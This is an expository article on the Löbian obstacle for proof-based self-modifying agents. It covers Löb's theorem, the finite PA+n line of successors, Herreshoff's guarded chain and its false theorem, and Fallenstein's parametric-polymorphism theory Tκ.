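# Whether every escape from the Löbian obstacle must give up soundness, trust or goal completion

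## The obstacle and the three things a solution might give up

The Löbian obstacle is a problem in mathematical logic about agents that act only on what they can prove and that may build other agents. Suppose such an agent could build a second agent, perhaps a faster or better informed one, to pursue the same goal. It would first have to prove that doing so serves the goal. The second agent will also act on proofs, so the first has to rely on proofs that nobody has found yet. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 prevents this, because no consistent set of axioms can prove in advance that everything it will prove is true.

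Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff gave the problem its standard form in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, a 2013 paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They call agents "tiling" if they approve the building of agents like themselves, as one floor tile continues the pattern of the last. An agent that rewrites its own program faces the same problem, because the old version has to approve the new one. "Successor" here means any agent that another agent builds to pursue the same goal, including an agent's modified self.

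Researchers who work on self-improving AI still treat the obstacle as a limit. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, list it as one of two formal obstacles to repeated self-improvement and conclude that it prevents a system from fully certifying its successor. Their design therefore uses approximate trust over a limited number of steps. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, cite it as related to their theorem that no automatic check can accept every real improvement to a program and reject everything else.

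### An agent that acts only on proofs

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's agent has a goal G, a list of possible acts, and a theory T, meaning the axioms from which it proves things. The usual starting point for T is Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the whole numbers with addition, multiplication and proof by induction. Arithmetic can express goals about a toy world that runs in steps by fixed laws. A computer could simulate such a world, so "the lamp is on at step t" becomes a property of the number t that a finite calculation can check, and a goal becomes a statement about numbers.

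The rule of action is short. The agent takes an act b only if it has found a proof in T of this statement:

> If b happens, then either nothing of importance happens or G comes about.

The first alternative is the null outcome, which Yudkowsky and Herreshoff write as ∅. An agent does nothing if it finds no such proof for any act on its list.

Now let the agent, call it A, consider building a successor B with the same goal, the same rule and the same theory. Building B is itself an act, so A needs a proof that building B leads to ∅ or G. It can get most of the way:

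1. A reads B's design and proves that B will take an act b only if T proves "if b, then ∅ or G".
2. A also proves that if B takes no act at all, the outcome is ∅.
3. That leaves the case in which B takes some act b. In this case A can prove that *T proves* "if b, then ∅ or G".
4. What A needs for its licence is the plain statement "if b, then ∅ or G".

The whole difficulty lies between the last two lines. A has to pass from "B has proved it" to "it is true".

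If A had B's proof, it could check each line and accept the conclusion as its own theorem. But A does not know which act B will take, and Yudkowsky and Herreshoff think it should not have to. They call this the Vingean principle, after the novelist Vernor Vinge. If A could work out B's exact acts beforehand, B would hardly be smarter than A, and there would be little reason to build it. So A may prove general statements about the acts B might take, but may not rely on predicting the particular one. To justify building B, A needs a general rule for inferring that a statement is true from the fact that it is provable, even when A has never seen the proof.

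The null outcome is also useful here because, without it, A would have to prove that B will find a proof and act on it. A could hardly do that without running B's search itself.

### Löb's theorem

A proof is a finite string of symbols, so a number can code it. "T proves φ" can therefore be expressed in arithmetic as the statement that some number codes a proof of φ from T's axioms, written □φ. The permission that A needs has the form □φ → φ, "if T proves φ, then φ". A theory trusts T for a class of statements if it proves □φ → φ for every φ in that class. Full trust is trust for every statement of arithmetic.

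By Löb's theorem, T proves □φ → φ only when T already proves φ. So A can have the trust it is looking for only for statements that T already proves, and A doesn't need it for those.

The proof uses the diagonal lemma and three facts about □, known as the Hilbert–Bernays–Löb provability conditions. First, if T proves X, then T also proves □X, since checking a given proof is a finite calculation. Second, T proves that if □(X → Y) and □X hold, then □Y holds. Third, T proves that □X implies □□X. By the diagonal lemma, for any φ there is a sentence L such that T proves L is equivalent to □L → φ, so L amounts to "if T proves this very sentence, then φ". Now assume that T proves □φ → φ.

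1. By the choice of L, T proves L → (□L → φ).
2. Since T proves this, it also proves □(L → (□L → φ)).
3. Two applications of the second condition give □L → (□□L → □φ).
4. The third condition gives □L → □□L, so T proves □L → □φ.
5. Here the assumption comes in: □φ → φ turns the last line into □L → φ.
6. But □L → φ is equivalent to L, so T proves L.
7. Since T proves L, it proves □L.
8. Lines 5 and 7 together give φ.

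Only the fifth line uses the assumption. The argument is related to Curry's paradox, in which the sentence "if this sentence is true, then the moon is made of cheese" seems to prove that the moon is made of cheese. Replacing "true" with "provable" makes the reasoning sound, and the result is a theorem.

A shorter proof uses Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, that no consistent theory of this strength proves its own consistency. Suppose again that T proves □φ → φ, and add "not φ" to T as an axiom. The enlarged theory proves that T does not prove φ, which is equivalent to proving its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem the enlarged theory is therefore inconsistent, so T proves φ.

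If the agent's designer adds the needed trust to T as axioms, one for each act on B's list, then by Löb's theorem T proves "if b, then ∅ or G" for every one of those acts, including the disastrous ones. The rule of action then permits them all. If the designer adds a trust axiom for every statement, T proves 0 = 1.

Giving B a different theory that is stronger than T does not help either. If T proves that everything provable in T is also provable in B's theory, then trusting B's theory means trusting T, and the same proof applies.

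Löb's original theorem puts no limit on the length of proofs, but a real agent has limited time to search. *Math for AI safety* (2026) lists as an open problem how many symbols the shortest proof of φ may need, given a proof of □φ → φ that is k symbols long. A polynomial bound with explicit constants would show how large an agent's search budget must be before the theorem affects it in practice.

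### The finite line of successors

If B's theory can't be the same as A's or stronger, it can still be weaker. PA+1 is Peano arithmetic (PA) together with the axiom "if PA proves φ, then φ" for every arithmetical statement φ, including statements with a blank for a number. PA+2 has the corresponding axioms for PA+1, and PA+3 has them for PA+2. What PA proves about the whole numbers is true, so the axioms of PA+1 are true, and the same reasoning applies to each later theory. All of these theories are therefore consistent.

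An agent that uses PA+3 can license a successor that uses PA+2. It reaches the point where "PA+2 proves that b leads to ∅ or G", and its own axioms carry it over to "b leads to ∅ or G". The successor can license one that uses PA+1, and that one can license an agent that uses plain PA. There the line stops, three generations after it began, because PA has no axiom that vouches for PA. (PA does vouch for fragments of itself that allow induction only for simpler statements, so a designer could eke out the line a little, with a weaker agent at each step.)

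Starting with a stronger theory allows more generations of successors, but still only finitely many. An agent that uses PA+1000 can have a thousand. All the theories PA+n can be combined into a single theory, PA+ω, which proves each of them sound, but an agent that uses PA+ω must still give its successor some particular PA+n, which again allows only finitely many generations. The same happens from any higher starting point in this hierarchy, because the ordinals that index it, which extend the counting numbers past the finite ones, contain no infinite descending sequence.

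The descent also costs mathematical strength. In the hydra game of the logicians Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris, a player cuts heads off a branching monster that grows new ones after each cut. However the player chooses, the monster dies after finitely many cuts. For each particular height of hydra, PA proves that hydras of that height die. It does not prove the single statement that hydras of all heights die. PA+1 does: it proves that PA has a proof for every height, and its extra axioms turn those proofs into truths. So an agent on PA would have to turn down some plans that its parent on PA+1 could have approved. (Statements of this pattern, provable for each number but not for all numbers at once, serve Yudkowsky and Herreshoff as guards, conditions on which one theory's trust in the next depends.)

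### Extra numbers, and four kinds of goal

A theory's models show why it cannot prove that everything it proves is true. A model of a theory is any structure in which all its axioms hold. The ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on form the standard model of PA. In 1934 Thoralf Skolem constructed nonstandard models, which also contain elements larger than every ordinary number. One can add and multiply these extra elements too. No set of axioms of the kind PA uses can rule out such models.

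By Gödel's completeness theorem, a theory proves exactly the statements that hold in all its models. PA does not prove its own consistency, so it has a model in which some "number" codes a proof of 0 = 1. That number must be one of the extra ones the model contains beyond the ordinary numbers, and the "proof" it codes has more lines than any ordinary number can count. In this model □(0 = 1) holds and 0 = 1 fails, so PA does not prove "if PA proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1".

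Extra numbers matter to an agent because time steps are numbers too. The theory formed by adding the axiom "PA is inconsistent" to PA is consistent, but all its models are nonstandard. It proves that some number encodes a proof of a contradiction in PA, though no standard number does. An agent using such a theory might prove that the roof gets mended at some step, even if that step is an extra number in every model of the theory. The proof could then be valid although the roof is never mended.

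How vulnerable a goal is to this problem depends on its logical form. Logicians classify statements by how "for every" and "there is" alternate in front of a core that a finite calculation can check. Four kinds are enough here.

| Kind | Form | Everyday goal | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Π1, a never-goal | For every time t, the check on t comes out right | The dam never bursts | One burst refutes it; no observation confirms it |
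| Σ1, an eventual goal | There is a time t at which the check comes out right | The letter arrives at some time | One arrival confirms it; no observation refutes it |
| Π2 | For every time s there is a time t that fits it | Every fire that breaks out goes out at some later time | No finite observation, either way |
| Σ2 | There is a time s such that every later time t is right | From some day on, nobody ever catches smallpox again | No finite observation, either way |

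A theory is sound if everything it proves about the ordinary numbers is true. It can also be sound for only one kind of statement, and a consistent theory that contains PA is always sound for never-goals, which are Π1 statements. Suppose such a theory proves that the dam never bursts, but the dam bursts at step 500. PA can carry out the finite calculation that shows the burst, so the theory also proves that the dam bursts, which contradicts its consistency. For theories that contain PA, soundness for Π1 statements is therefore equivalent to consistency, and to trust a successor's theory about never-goals it is enough to prove that theory consistent.

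A weaker requirement would not be enough, even for a goal with a deadline. "The letter arrives by Friday" is simpler than any of the four kinds because a finite check can decide it. But to trust another theory's proofs of such statements, a builder must at least prove that the theory never proves a false one, such as 0 = 1, which again means proving the theory consistent.

Eventual goals require more than consistency. PA with the added axiom "PA is inconsistent" is consistent, so whenever it proves that something never happens, that is true, yet the added axiom is a false Σ1 statement. A theory that is sound for Σ1 statements is also sound for Π2 statements, because if it proves that every fire goes out, it proves of each particular fire that it goes out, and each of these is a Σ1 statement and so true. Soundness for Σ1 does not guarantee soundness for Σ2. A theory can be right about every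 letter it proves will arrive and still prove, falsely, that smallpox ends for good on some day.

This sorting also explains why two tempting rewordings of the rule of action fail. One replaces "b is safe", short for "b leads to ∅ or G", with a self-referring condition ψ(b), which holds if b is safe or if T proves ψ(b). The agent acts once it has proved ψ(b). The step from "B has proved ψ(b)" to ψ(b) now holds by definition. But then T proves □ψ(b) → ψ(b) for every act b, so by Löb's theorem T proves ψ(b) for every act, safe or not, and the rule permits them all.

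The other rewording permits b if T proves that b is safe, or proves that it proves it, and so on through any finite number k of layers. A learns that T proves "there is a number k of layers that ends in a proof of safety", and needs to conclude that such a k exists. This requires T to trust its own proofs of a Σ1 statement, which it cannot do here, just as it cannot do so for 0 = 1. In a nonstandard model, k may be a nonstandard number, in which case the layers never end in a proof.

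Requiring proof rules out some real improvements even before successors come in. Moser and colleagues score a program 1 if it halts with output 1 on a fixed input, and 0 otherwise. To show that a new program beats an old one, a check must establish that the old one never halts with output 1, which is a Π1 fact. A computer can list everything that a fixed proof system proves, but it can't list all the true improvements, so a check that accepts only proved improvements misses infinitely many real ones. This loss affects single updates and comes from the incompleteness of proof in general, so a way round the Löbian obstacle, which concerns whole lines of successors, would not remove it.

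### The general claim

Zhang and colleagues argue that a system cannot fully certify its successor because a consistent system cannot prove its own soundness. Löb's theorem supports that conclusion only where the builder can prove that its successor's theory contains its own. The agent on PA+3 certifies its successor completely, and both use true theories. Repeating this step endlessly fails, but Löb's theorem does not by itself forbid an endless line of agents that each have a different theory.

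The general claim, which goes further than the theorem, is that any scheme that lets agents license an endless series of successors with the same goal must give up soundness, full trust or the completion of some goals. A counterexample would have to keep soundness, full trust and the completion of every goal throughout an infinite chain of theories T_0, T_1, T_2, ..., where the agent that uses T_n builds the agent that uses T_{n+1}.

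Soundness requires every T_n to prove only truths about the ordinary numbers. A chain that meets this requirement is called a true chain. Consistency is not enough, as the example of the agent with the leaking roof shows.

Full trust requires that for every n and every arithmetical statement φ, T_n proves "if T_{n+1} proves φ, then φ". The range of statements covered may not shrink from one link to the next, and every theory in the chain must contain at least PA, so that the chain cannot be made endless by using weaker and weaker theories. The chain that starts from PA+3 is sound and fully trusting at each link, and fails only because it ends. How much an agent loses by giving up full trust depends on its goal. An agent that only ever has to prevent something needs its successor's theory to be right about Π1 statements, and might never use trust in any others. It would then lose nothing by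 giving up full trust.

Completion requires that the scheme also serve goals with "eventually" in them, and that these goals then come about. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's rule of action is too weak to ensure this, because it requires only "∅ or G" and never G alone. The difference doesn't matter if the goal is that the agent never opens a certain sluice, since an agent that does nothing achieves that goal. But if the goal is that a letter arrives at some time, the rule requires the letter to arrive only if the agent disturbs anything. An agent that sits still for ever satisfies the rule. So does an endless line of agents that each build the next and do nothing else, provided that the building counts as disturbing nothing. Completion therefore has to mean G without the alternative. An agent can fail to meet this demand without making a mistake at any single step. For example, if its goal is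 that somebody presses a button at some time, it can leave the pressing to its successor, which may do the same.

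## Endless chains of theories that vouch for the next (2013)

The line of agents that starts from PA+3 ends because each agent uses a weaker theory than its parent, and PA is at the bottom. A designer who wants an endless line could try doing away with the bottom, so that every agent has a theory of the same form. For every number n, let T_n consist of the axioms of PA together with full trust in T_{n+1}. For each formula φ(x) of arithmetic, T_n then has this axiom:

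> For every number x, if T_{n+1} proves φ(x), then φ(x).

An agent that uses T_0 could license a successor that uses T_1, which could license one that uses T_2, and so on for ever. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff show that this naive chain fails, even though no theory in it has an axiom about its own proofs and Löb's theorem therefore seems not to apply. They then show how to repair it.

### The naive chain and its collapse

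Definitions of this kind are legitimate, although they look circular. This one defines T_0 in terms of T_1, T_1 in terms of T_2, and so on without end. Stiennon's *Recursively-Defined Logical Theories Are Well-Defined* sets out the proof, which Will Sawin found with some help from Benja Fallenstein at a December 2013 workshop of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The diagonal lemma, which supplied the sentence L in the proof of Löb's theorem, also supplies a single formula that defines all the theories at once, so at least one chain fits the definition.

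Only one chain satisfies the definition, and the proof uses Löb's theorem. Suppose that two chains, U_0, U_1, ... and V_0, V_1, ..., both satisfy it, and that PA proves they agree, meaning that U_n and V_n always have the same theorems. Each U_n contains PA, so it also proves that the chains agree, and in particular that "U_{n+1} proves φ" and "V_{n+1} proves φ" are equivalent. U_n therefore proves the trust axioms of V_n. By the same argument, V_n proves the trust axioms of U_n, so the chains agree. PA can carry out this argument, so it proves "if PA proves that the chains agree, then they agree". By Löb's theorem, PA proves that they agree.

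A proof in T_0 is a finite list of lines, some of which may be trust axioms about T_1. Raising every index in the list by one turns these into axioms about T_2, which belong to T_1, so the list becomes a proof in T_1. If the last line is 0 = 1, it contains no index and stays the same. Hence any contradiction in T_0 is also a contradiction in T_1, and T_0 can prove this. Because T_0 trusts T_1, it also proves that T_1 has no contradiction. T_0 therefore proves its own consistency, so by Gödel's second theorem it is inconsistent.

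"Raise every index" is imprecise because the indices sit inside coded formulas, but the uniqueness result makes it exact. The sequence T_1, T_2, T_3, ... satisfies the same definition as T_0, T_1, T_2, ..., so the two sequences are the same, and PA proves that T_0 and T_1 have the same theorems. Trusting T_1 therefore means trusting T_0.

Stiennon has an even shorter proof. Suppose every T_n is inconsistent and so proves every statement. PA plus full trust in T_{n+1} then also proves every statement, because T_{n+1} proves every φ and the trust axiom then yields φ. The inconsistent theories therefore satisfy the definition. Only one chain satisfies it, so the naive chain consists of inconsistent theories.

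### Herreshoff's guard

Marcello Herreshoff's repair makes the trust in each link conditional. The axioms of T_n become:

> If ψ(n), then for every number x, if T_{n+1} proves φ(x), then φ(x).

The guard ψ(n) is the condition that the number n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZF. ZF is Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, the standard axioms for sets, which suffice for nearly all ordinary mathematics, including a proof that PA is consistent.

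Checking the guard for a particular n means decoding n into a string of symbols and seeing whether that string is a ZF proof of 0 = 1. This is a finite calculation, which PA can reproduce. If ZF is consistent, no n encodes such a proof, so T_0 proves ψ(0), T_1 proves ψ(1), and so on. Each theory therefore has full, unconditional trust in the next one.

PA cannot prove that *all* the guards hold, because that would amount to proving ZF consistent. ZF proves everything PA proves about numbers, so if PA proved ZF consistent, ZF would prove its own consistency and, by Gödel's theorem, be inconsistent. The guards thus have the same pattern as the hydra game.

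T_0 can check each guard ψ(n) but cannot prove that they all hold, and this blocks the collapse. Shifting a proof from T_0 to T_1 now turns ψ(0) into ψ(1), which T_0 could check. But the proof may also mention T_1, whose definition refers to T_2 and so to every later theory, and all of their guards shift as well. T_0 would therefore need all the guards to show in general that shifted proofs remain proofs.

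An agent has little extra work to do in this scheme. Suppose that A uses T_0 and considers building B, which uses T_1. A checks that the number 0 does not encode a contradiction in ZF. This lets A trust T_1, and so justify building B. B can do the same for a successor that uses T_2 by checking the next number, and so on.

### A chain in which the guard fails at 3

If the number 3 encoded a contradiction in ZF, which it does not under any ordinary coding, PA would prove that ψ(3) is false. The guarded axiom "if ψ(3), then ..." would hold trivially and add nothing, so T_3 would be equivalent to PA. That would determine the earlier theories in turn, starting with T_2.

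| Theory | Guard | What its trust axioms amount to | Same theorems as |
|---|---|---|---|
| T_3 | Fails | Nothing | PA |
| T_2 | Holds | Trust in PA | PA+1 |
| T_1 | Holds | Trust in PA+1 | PA+2 |
| T_0 | Holds | Trust in PA+2 | PA+3 |

This is again the finite line of successors from PA+3. ψ(4) might hold even if ψ(3) fails, because Herreshoff's guard checks only the number n itself. T_4 would then trust T_5, but no agent in the line that starts from T_0 would reach T_4. A commenter on *Waterfall Truth Predicates*, a forum post about a similar construction, suggests a tidier guard, requiring that no number up to n encodes a contradiction in ZF. Then, once one guard fails, all the later ones fail too.

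The table also suggests a consistency proof. Fallenstein's *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent* gives it for a related chain, as a variation on a proof for the guarded chain, and the commenter on *Waterfall Truth Predicates* credits the underlying argument to Jacob Hilton. The argument is carried out inside set theory. If set theory is inconsistent, some number k is the first to encode a contradiction. With k in place of 3 in the table, T_0 has the same theorems as PA+k. Set theory proves every PA+k consistent, so in that case T_0 is consistent. Set theory therefore proves "if set theory is inconsistent, T_0 is consistent", which is equivalent to "if T_0 is inconsistent, set theory is consistent".

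The next step is argued outside set theory. If T_0 is inconsistent, some finite proof derives a contradiction from it. That proof can be checked in set theory, which then proves its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, set theory would then be inconsistent. So if set theory is consistent, T_0 is too.

### The first bad line

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's own proof reaches the same result in a different way. It extends PA with a new symbol, TRUE, and with axioms that make TRUE behave like truth for statements of arithmetic. In this extended theory, one can state that the axioms of PA are true and that the rules of logic preserve truth, and then argue as follows.

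1. Suppose that T_0 proves 0 = 1. The proof ends in a false line, so it has a first false line.
2. This line does not follow by logic from earlier lines, because those are all true. It is not an axiom of PA either. It must be one of the trust axioms of T_0.
3. A trust axiom has the form "if ψ(0), then if T_1 proves φ, then φ". It can be false only if ψ(0) is true, T_1 proves φ, and φ is false.
4. So T_1 has a proof that ends in a false line. The first false line in *that* proof must be a trust axiom of T_1, by the same reasoning. Hence ψ(1) is true, and T_2 also proves something false.
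5. By induction, ψ(n) is true for every n, which means that ZF is consistent.

The extended theory thus proves that if T_0 is inconsistent, then ZF is consistent. If T_0 were inconsistent, the extended theory could prove that it is, and so would prove that ZF is consistent. ZF proves everything the extended theory proves about numbers, so ZF would prove its own consistency. As before, Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules this out if ZF is consistent, so T_0 is consistent if ZF is.

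Both proofs assume that ZF is consistent, which few mathematicians doubt. Having two proofs is useful because the paper was an early, unreviewed draft that might contain mathematical errors, according to *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, the 2013 post that announced it.

If T_0 is consistent, so is every theory in the chain, because T_n proves everything T_{n+1} proves. If T_{n+1} proves φ, then T_n proves that this proof exists, and because T_n trusts T_{n+1}, it also proves φ.

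### How strength behaves along the chain

That containment is one-way, because T_n proves that T_{n+1} is consistent, and T_{n+1}, being consistent, cannot prove this about itself. So each agent in the line has slightly fewer theorems than its parent, as in the line that starts from PA+3, but in the endless chain the total loss stays small.

Every T_n contains PA. Since T_{n+1} contains PA and T_n trusts T_{n+1}, T_n also trusts PA, so it contains PA+1. This holds for every n, so T_{n+1} contains PA+1 too, which means T_n trusts PA+1 and contains PA+2. Repeating the step shows that every theory in the chain contains PA+k for every k. The thousandth agent can still prove that hydras of all heights die, and it can approve any plan that any agent in a line starting from PA+1000 could have approved.

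Logicians also measure a theory's strength by assigning it an ordinal. This ordinal can never rise along the chain, because each theory contains the next. Ordinals cannot keep falling forever, so the value must eventually stop changing. Fallenstein makes this argument for the related chain and concludes that an agent far enough along could have arbitrarily many successors of similar mathematical strength.

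The guarded chain does well on two of the three counts in the general claim, because it is endless and each theory in it fully trusts the next.

### What T_0 proves about set theory

The chain gives up soundness. Every theory in it proves that some guard fails, or equivalently that ZF is inconsistent. The derivation uses Löb's theorem again.

1. Suppose PA proves that every T_n proves F.
2. Every T_n contains PA, so every T_n proves that T_{n+1} proves F.
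3. T_n can now reason by cases. If ψ(n) holds, then T_n trusts T_{n+1}, and F follows. If ψ(n) does not hold, then a guard has failed, which is what F says.
4. Either way F follows, so every T_n proves F.

PA can carry out these steps, so it proves "if PA proves that every T_n proves F, then every T_n proves F". By Löb's theorem, PA therefore proves that every T_n proves F. A guard can't prevent this because, as the third step shows, it only gives T_n a second case to consider, and F holds in that case by definition.

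So T_0 proves ψ(n) for each ordinary number n, but it also proves that some ψ(n) is false. These theorems do not contradict each other, because in every model of T_0 the number that encodes the "proof" of a contradiction in ZF is nonstandard. Inside such a model the chain looks like the table above, with a nonstandard number in place of 3, and T_0 is at the top of a line that is finite within the model but longer than any ordinary number. An agent that uses T_0 can prove, for each particular generation, that its line of successors gets at least that far, but it can also prove that the line will end with an agent that is not permitted to build another.

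The axioms of PA are true, so the error must come from a false trust axiom in T_0. That axiom is "if T_1 proves F, then F", which is false because T_1 proves F and F is false. T_1 has the corresponding false axiom about T_2. The regress in the first-bad-line argument really happens for F. It would have led to a contradiction if it had started from 0 = 1 and ZF had no way to rule it out. Each theory proves its false theorem by relying on the next, and the error does not begin at any theory in the chain.

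The guard has to watch a theory that the chain cannot prove consistent, so a designer cannot make the false theorem less serious by choosing a weak theory such as PA. If the guard watched PA, every T_n would prove that PA is inconsistent. But every T_n also trusts the next theory, which contains PA, so it would prove that PA is consistent too, and every theory in the chain would be inconsistent. PA+1, PA+2 and so on fail for the same reason, since every T_n trusts all of them.

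The guard can also refer to T_0 itself, with ψ(n) stating that n does not encode a contradiction in T_0. Fallenstein uses this trick for the related chain, and it works for the guarded chain as well. If T_0 had a contradiction, the guard would fail at that point and T_0 would have the same theorems as some PA+k, but PA+k is consistent. The consistency proof no longer needs ZF. However, the chain still has a false theorem, because every theory in it now proves that T_0 is inconsistent.

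Other constructions also give up soundness. The logician Albert Visser built a chain of this kind, and Łełyk and Walsh (2025) point out in *Descending Sequences in Reflection Hierarchies* that its theories also prove false Σ1 statements. *Waterfall Truth Predicates* applies Herreshoff's guard to truth instead of proof. It starts from Alfred Tarski's theorem that no language of this kind can define truth for all its own sentences, and proposes an endless series of truth predicates, each of which covers sentences about the later ones if its guard holds. The resulting theory can express an endless list of sentences, each stating that all the later ones are false. It proves each of them false, but if they are all false, then each is true, because the later ones are false as it states. So no reading of the truth predicates over the ordinary numbers makes all the theorems true.

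A theorem from December 2013 shows that any endless chain with full trust at every link must contain unsound theories if a computer program can list the chain.

### Whether the false belief does harm

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff partly defend the scheme on the grounds that a belief like this may do no practical harm. An agent that uses T_0 will never act on a specific wrong number, because it can prove, for each number it could write down, that the number does not encode a contradiction in ZF. T_0 is also consistent and contains PA, so its theorems about never-goals and goals with a deadline are all true. The same goes for every later theory in the chain. An agent whose only aim is to keep the dam from bursting could therefore use T_0 without harm.

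An agent with an eventual goal, however, can fail. Suppose the goal G is for the roof to be mended at some time, and the agent can strip off the old roof and set a machine to search through all the proofs in ZF, putting on a new roof as soon as it finds a contradiction. T_0 proves that the machine will find one, and therefore that this act leads to G, so the rule of action permits it. The agent strips off the old roof, but the machine runs for ever and never puts on a new one. Each step of the reasoning is valid, and a successor on T_1 would approve the same plan.

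The false theorem also undermines the reason for using proofs. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* raises the concern that an AI which rewrites itself many times might run a small, separate risk of disaster at each rewrite, and that these risks would add up. Proofs avoid this because a theorem is as reliable as the axioms it comes from, however many steps lie between them. But this holds only if the axioms are true, and in the guarded chain, the axioms that each agent relies on to license its successor are false.

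Yudkowsky and Herreshoff therefore present the chain as a technical result showing that endless licensing is possible without a loss of strength. They do not recommend it as a way for a real agent to reason. A rational agent should not conclude that ZF is inconsistent when nobody has found a contradiction in it, and it should not use a theory that is false of the ordinary numbers.

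## Parametric polymorphism and trust for an unspecified number of steps (2012–2015)

The guarded chain proves a falsehood because each theory in it trusts the next outright. Benja Fallenstein, later a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had proposed a more cautious scheme in 2012, and Yudkowsky and Herreshoff work through it in their paper. Every agent in the line uses the same theory, Tκ, whose trust in itself depends on an unknown number κ (the Greek letter kappa). The scheme is called parametric polymorphism, after the programming term for code that works unchanged on data of any type, because one piece of reasoning has to work for any value of κ.

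### A theory with an unknown number in it

Tκ consists of the axioms of PA, a new symbol κ that behaves like the name of a whole number, and a set of trust axioms. No axiom fixes which number κ is. For each formula φ(x), which may itself mention κ, there is this trust axiom:

> If κ > 0, then for every number x, if Tκ proves φ(x), then φ(x) holds with κ–1 in place of κ.

If Tκ proves that the dam holds for κ days and κ is above 0, the axiom implies that the dam holds for κ–1 days, so each use of trust shortens the guaranteed period by a day. The axioms of Tκ refer to proofs in Tκ, which the diagonal lemma allows, as it does for the chains.

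The axiom contains two precautions, and the scheme needs both. Without the condition κ > 0, Tκ proves its own consistency, so by Gödel's second theorem it is inconsistent. Without the subtraction, taking φ to be "κ = 0" turns the axiom into "if κ > 0 and Tκ proves κ = 0, then κ = 0". If κ is not above 0, it is 0 anyway, so Tκ proves "if Tκ proves κ = 0, then κ = 0". By Löb's theorem it then proves κ = 0, and the condition for trust never holds. With the subtraction, the axiom yields only that if κ > 0 and Tκ proves κ = 0, then κ – 1 = 0 and so κ = 1, and Löb's theorem does not apply to that.

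### Why everything Tκ proves is true

Since κ has no fixed meaning, "Tκ is sound" has to mean that its theorems are true of the ordinary numbers whatever number κ denotes. The proof is by induction, starting from κ = 0.

1. Let κ denote 0. The axioms of PA are true. Each trust axiom begins "if κ > 0", so it holds trivially. All the axioms are therefore true, and so is everything that follows from them.
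2. Now suppose that all the axioms are true when κ denotes n. Then every theorem of Tκ is true when κ denotes n.
3. Let κ denote n+1. A trust axiom now states that if Tκ proves φ(x), then φ(x) holds with n in place of κ. By the second step, it does.

So the axioms are true for every value of κ. The argument needs only the truth of PA's axioms, whereas both consistency proofs for the guarded chain also assume that ZF is consistent. The induction works because it has a base case, which the guarded chain lacks.

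Any theorem of Tκ that does not mention κ is true. Tκ proves neither κ > 0, which is false when κ denotes 0, nor κ < 1000, which is false when κ denotes 1000. An agent that uses Tκ therefore never concludes that its future is short or that it is long.

Tκ is closely related to the finite line PA, PA+1, PA+2 and so on. Adding an assumption about κ to Tκ gives exactly the strength of one theory in that line:

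| Added assumption | Theorems that do not mention κ are those of |
|---|---|
| κ = 0 | PA |
| κ = 1 | PA+1 |
| κ = 2 | PA+2 |
| κ = m | PA+m |
| None | PA |

When κ is 1, the trust axioms state that whatever Tκ proves in the case κ = 0 is true, and this includes all of PA. When κ is 2, they state the same for the case κ = 1, and so on. The last row may look disappointing because a theorem proved without an assumption has to hold in every case, including κ = 0, where the trust axioms add nothing. A designer who wants more mathematics than PA offers can start the same construction from a stronger theory, such as set theory.

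### How a parent vouches for its successor

The agents' goal also has to mention κ. Suppose that an agent A acts at step t and wants the world to stay safe. Its rule is to take an act b only if it has found a proof in Tκ of this statement:

> If b happens, then every step from t to t+κ is safe.

A considers building B, which will act at step t+1 by the same rule, so B's proofs concern the steps from t+1 to t+1+κ. If B finds no proof, it stops, and A can show that the world then stays safe. A reasons inside Tκ, treating κ = 0 and κ > 0 as separate cases.

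When κ = 0, only step t has to be safe. A can check that building B does no harm at that step without trusting B.

**If κ > 0**, step t is safe for the same reason. If B later stops, the remaining steps are safe too. Otherwise B takes some act c, and A knows from B's design that Tκ then proves "if c happens, then every step from t+1 to t+1+κ is safe". The trust axiom, with x standing for the act that A cannot predict, replaces κ with κ–1, so every step from t+1 to t+κ is safe. Together with step t, this makes every step from t to t+κ safe, which is what A had to show.

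A has proved the statement without knowing κ, so it may build B. The trust axiom shortens B's guarantee by one step at the far end, but that guarantee also starts one step later than A's, so it still covers every step A needs. B has the same theory and the same rule as A, so it can justify building its own successor by the same argument, and the sequence can continue indefinitely. κ does not decrease from one agent to the next, since each agent looks κ steps ahead from its own time.

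The result is better than it appears to the agents. If Tκ proves that building B keeps every step from t to t+κ safe, that statement is true for every value of κ, so every later step is safe. An agent whose goal is that the dam never bursts fully achieves its goal, and all its beliefs along the way are true.

### The price inside the theory

The agent cannot draw that last conclusion itself, because it would need a rule that turns a theorem about κ into a theorem about all numbers, and such a rule would bring back the Löbian obstacle. Tκ proves "if κ > 0, then Tκ never proves 0 = 1". The rule would turn this into the same statement for every number, including 1, and Tκ would then prove its own consistency. Dan Willard has built theories that do prove their own consistency, but they are far weaker than PA. So within the theory the future always has an unknown finite length, and the agent makes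 no claims about what comes after.

Tκ keeps soundness but gives up full trust. It proves "if Tκ proves φ, then φ" only for statements it already proves, as Löb's theorem requires of any consistent theory. Its remaining trust depends on the condition κ > 0, which no agent in the line can ever establish. An agent in the guarded chain can check its condition, but its theory has a false theorem.

For this reason κ has to appear in the goal. Suppose A's goal is that the dam never bursts, with no mention of κ. A still has to deal with the case κ = 0, where it can't trust any proof B finds, so it is in the same position as an agent using plain PA. With κ in the goal, A needs no trust in that case because it has nothing to prove about B.

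This also affects how much mathematics an agent can use. PA does not prove that hydras of all heights die, but Tκ does if κ > 0. Suppose a plan is harmless now, and will be safe from the next step on if hydras of all heights die. The agent can approve it, because if κ is 0, only the present step counts, and if κ is above 0, the hydras die. More generally, a danger d steps away matters only if κ is at least d, in which case the agent can use all of PA+d to reason about it. A successor facing a danger d steps away can also use all of PA+d, so successive agents do not lose mathematical strength.

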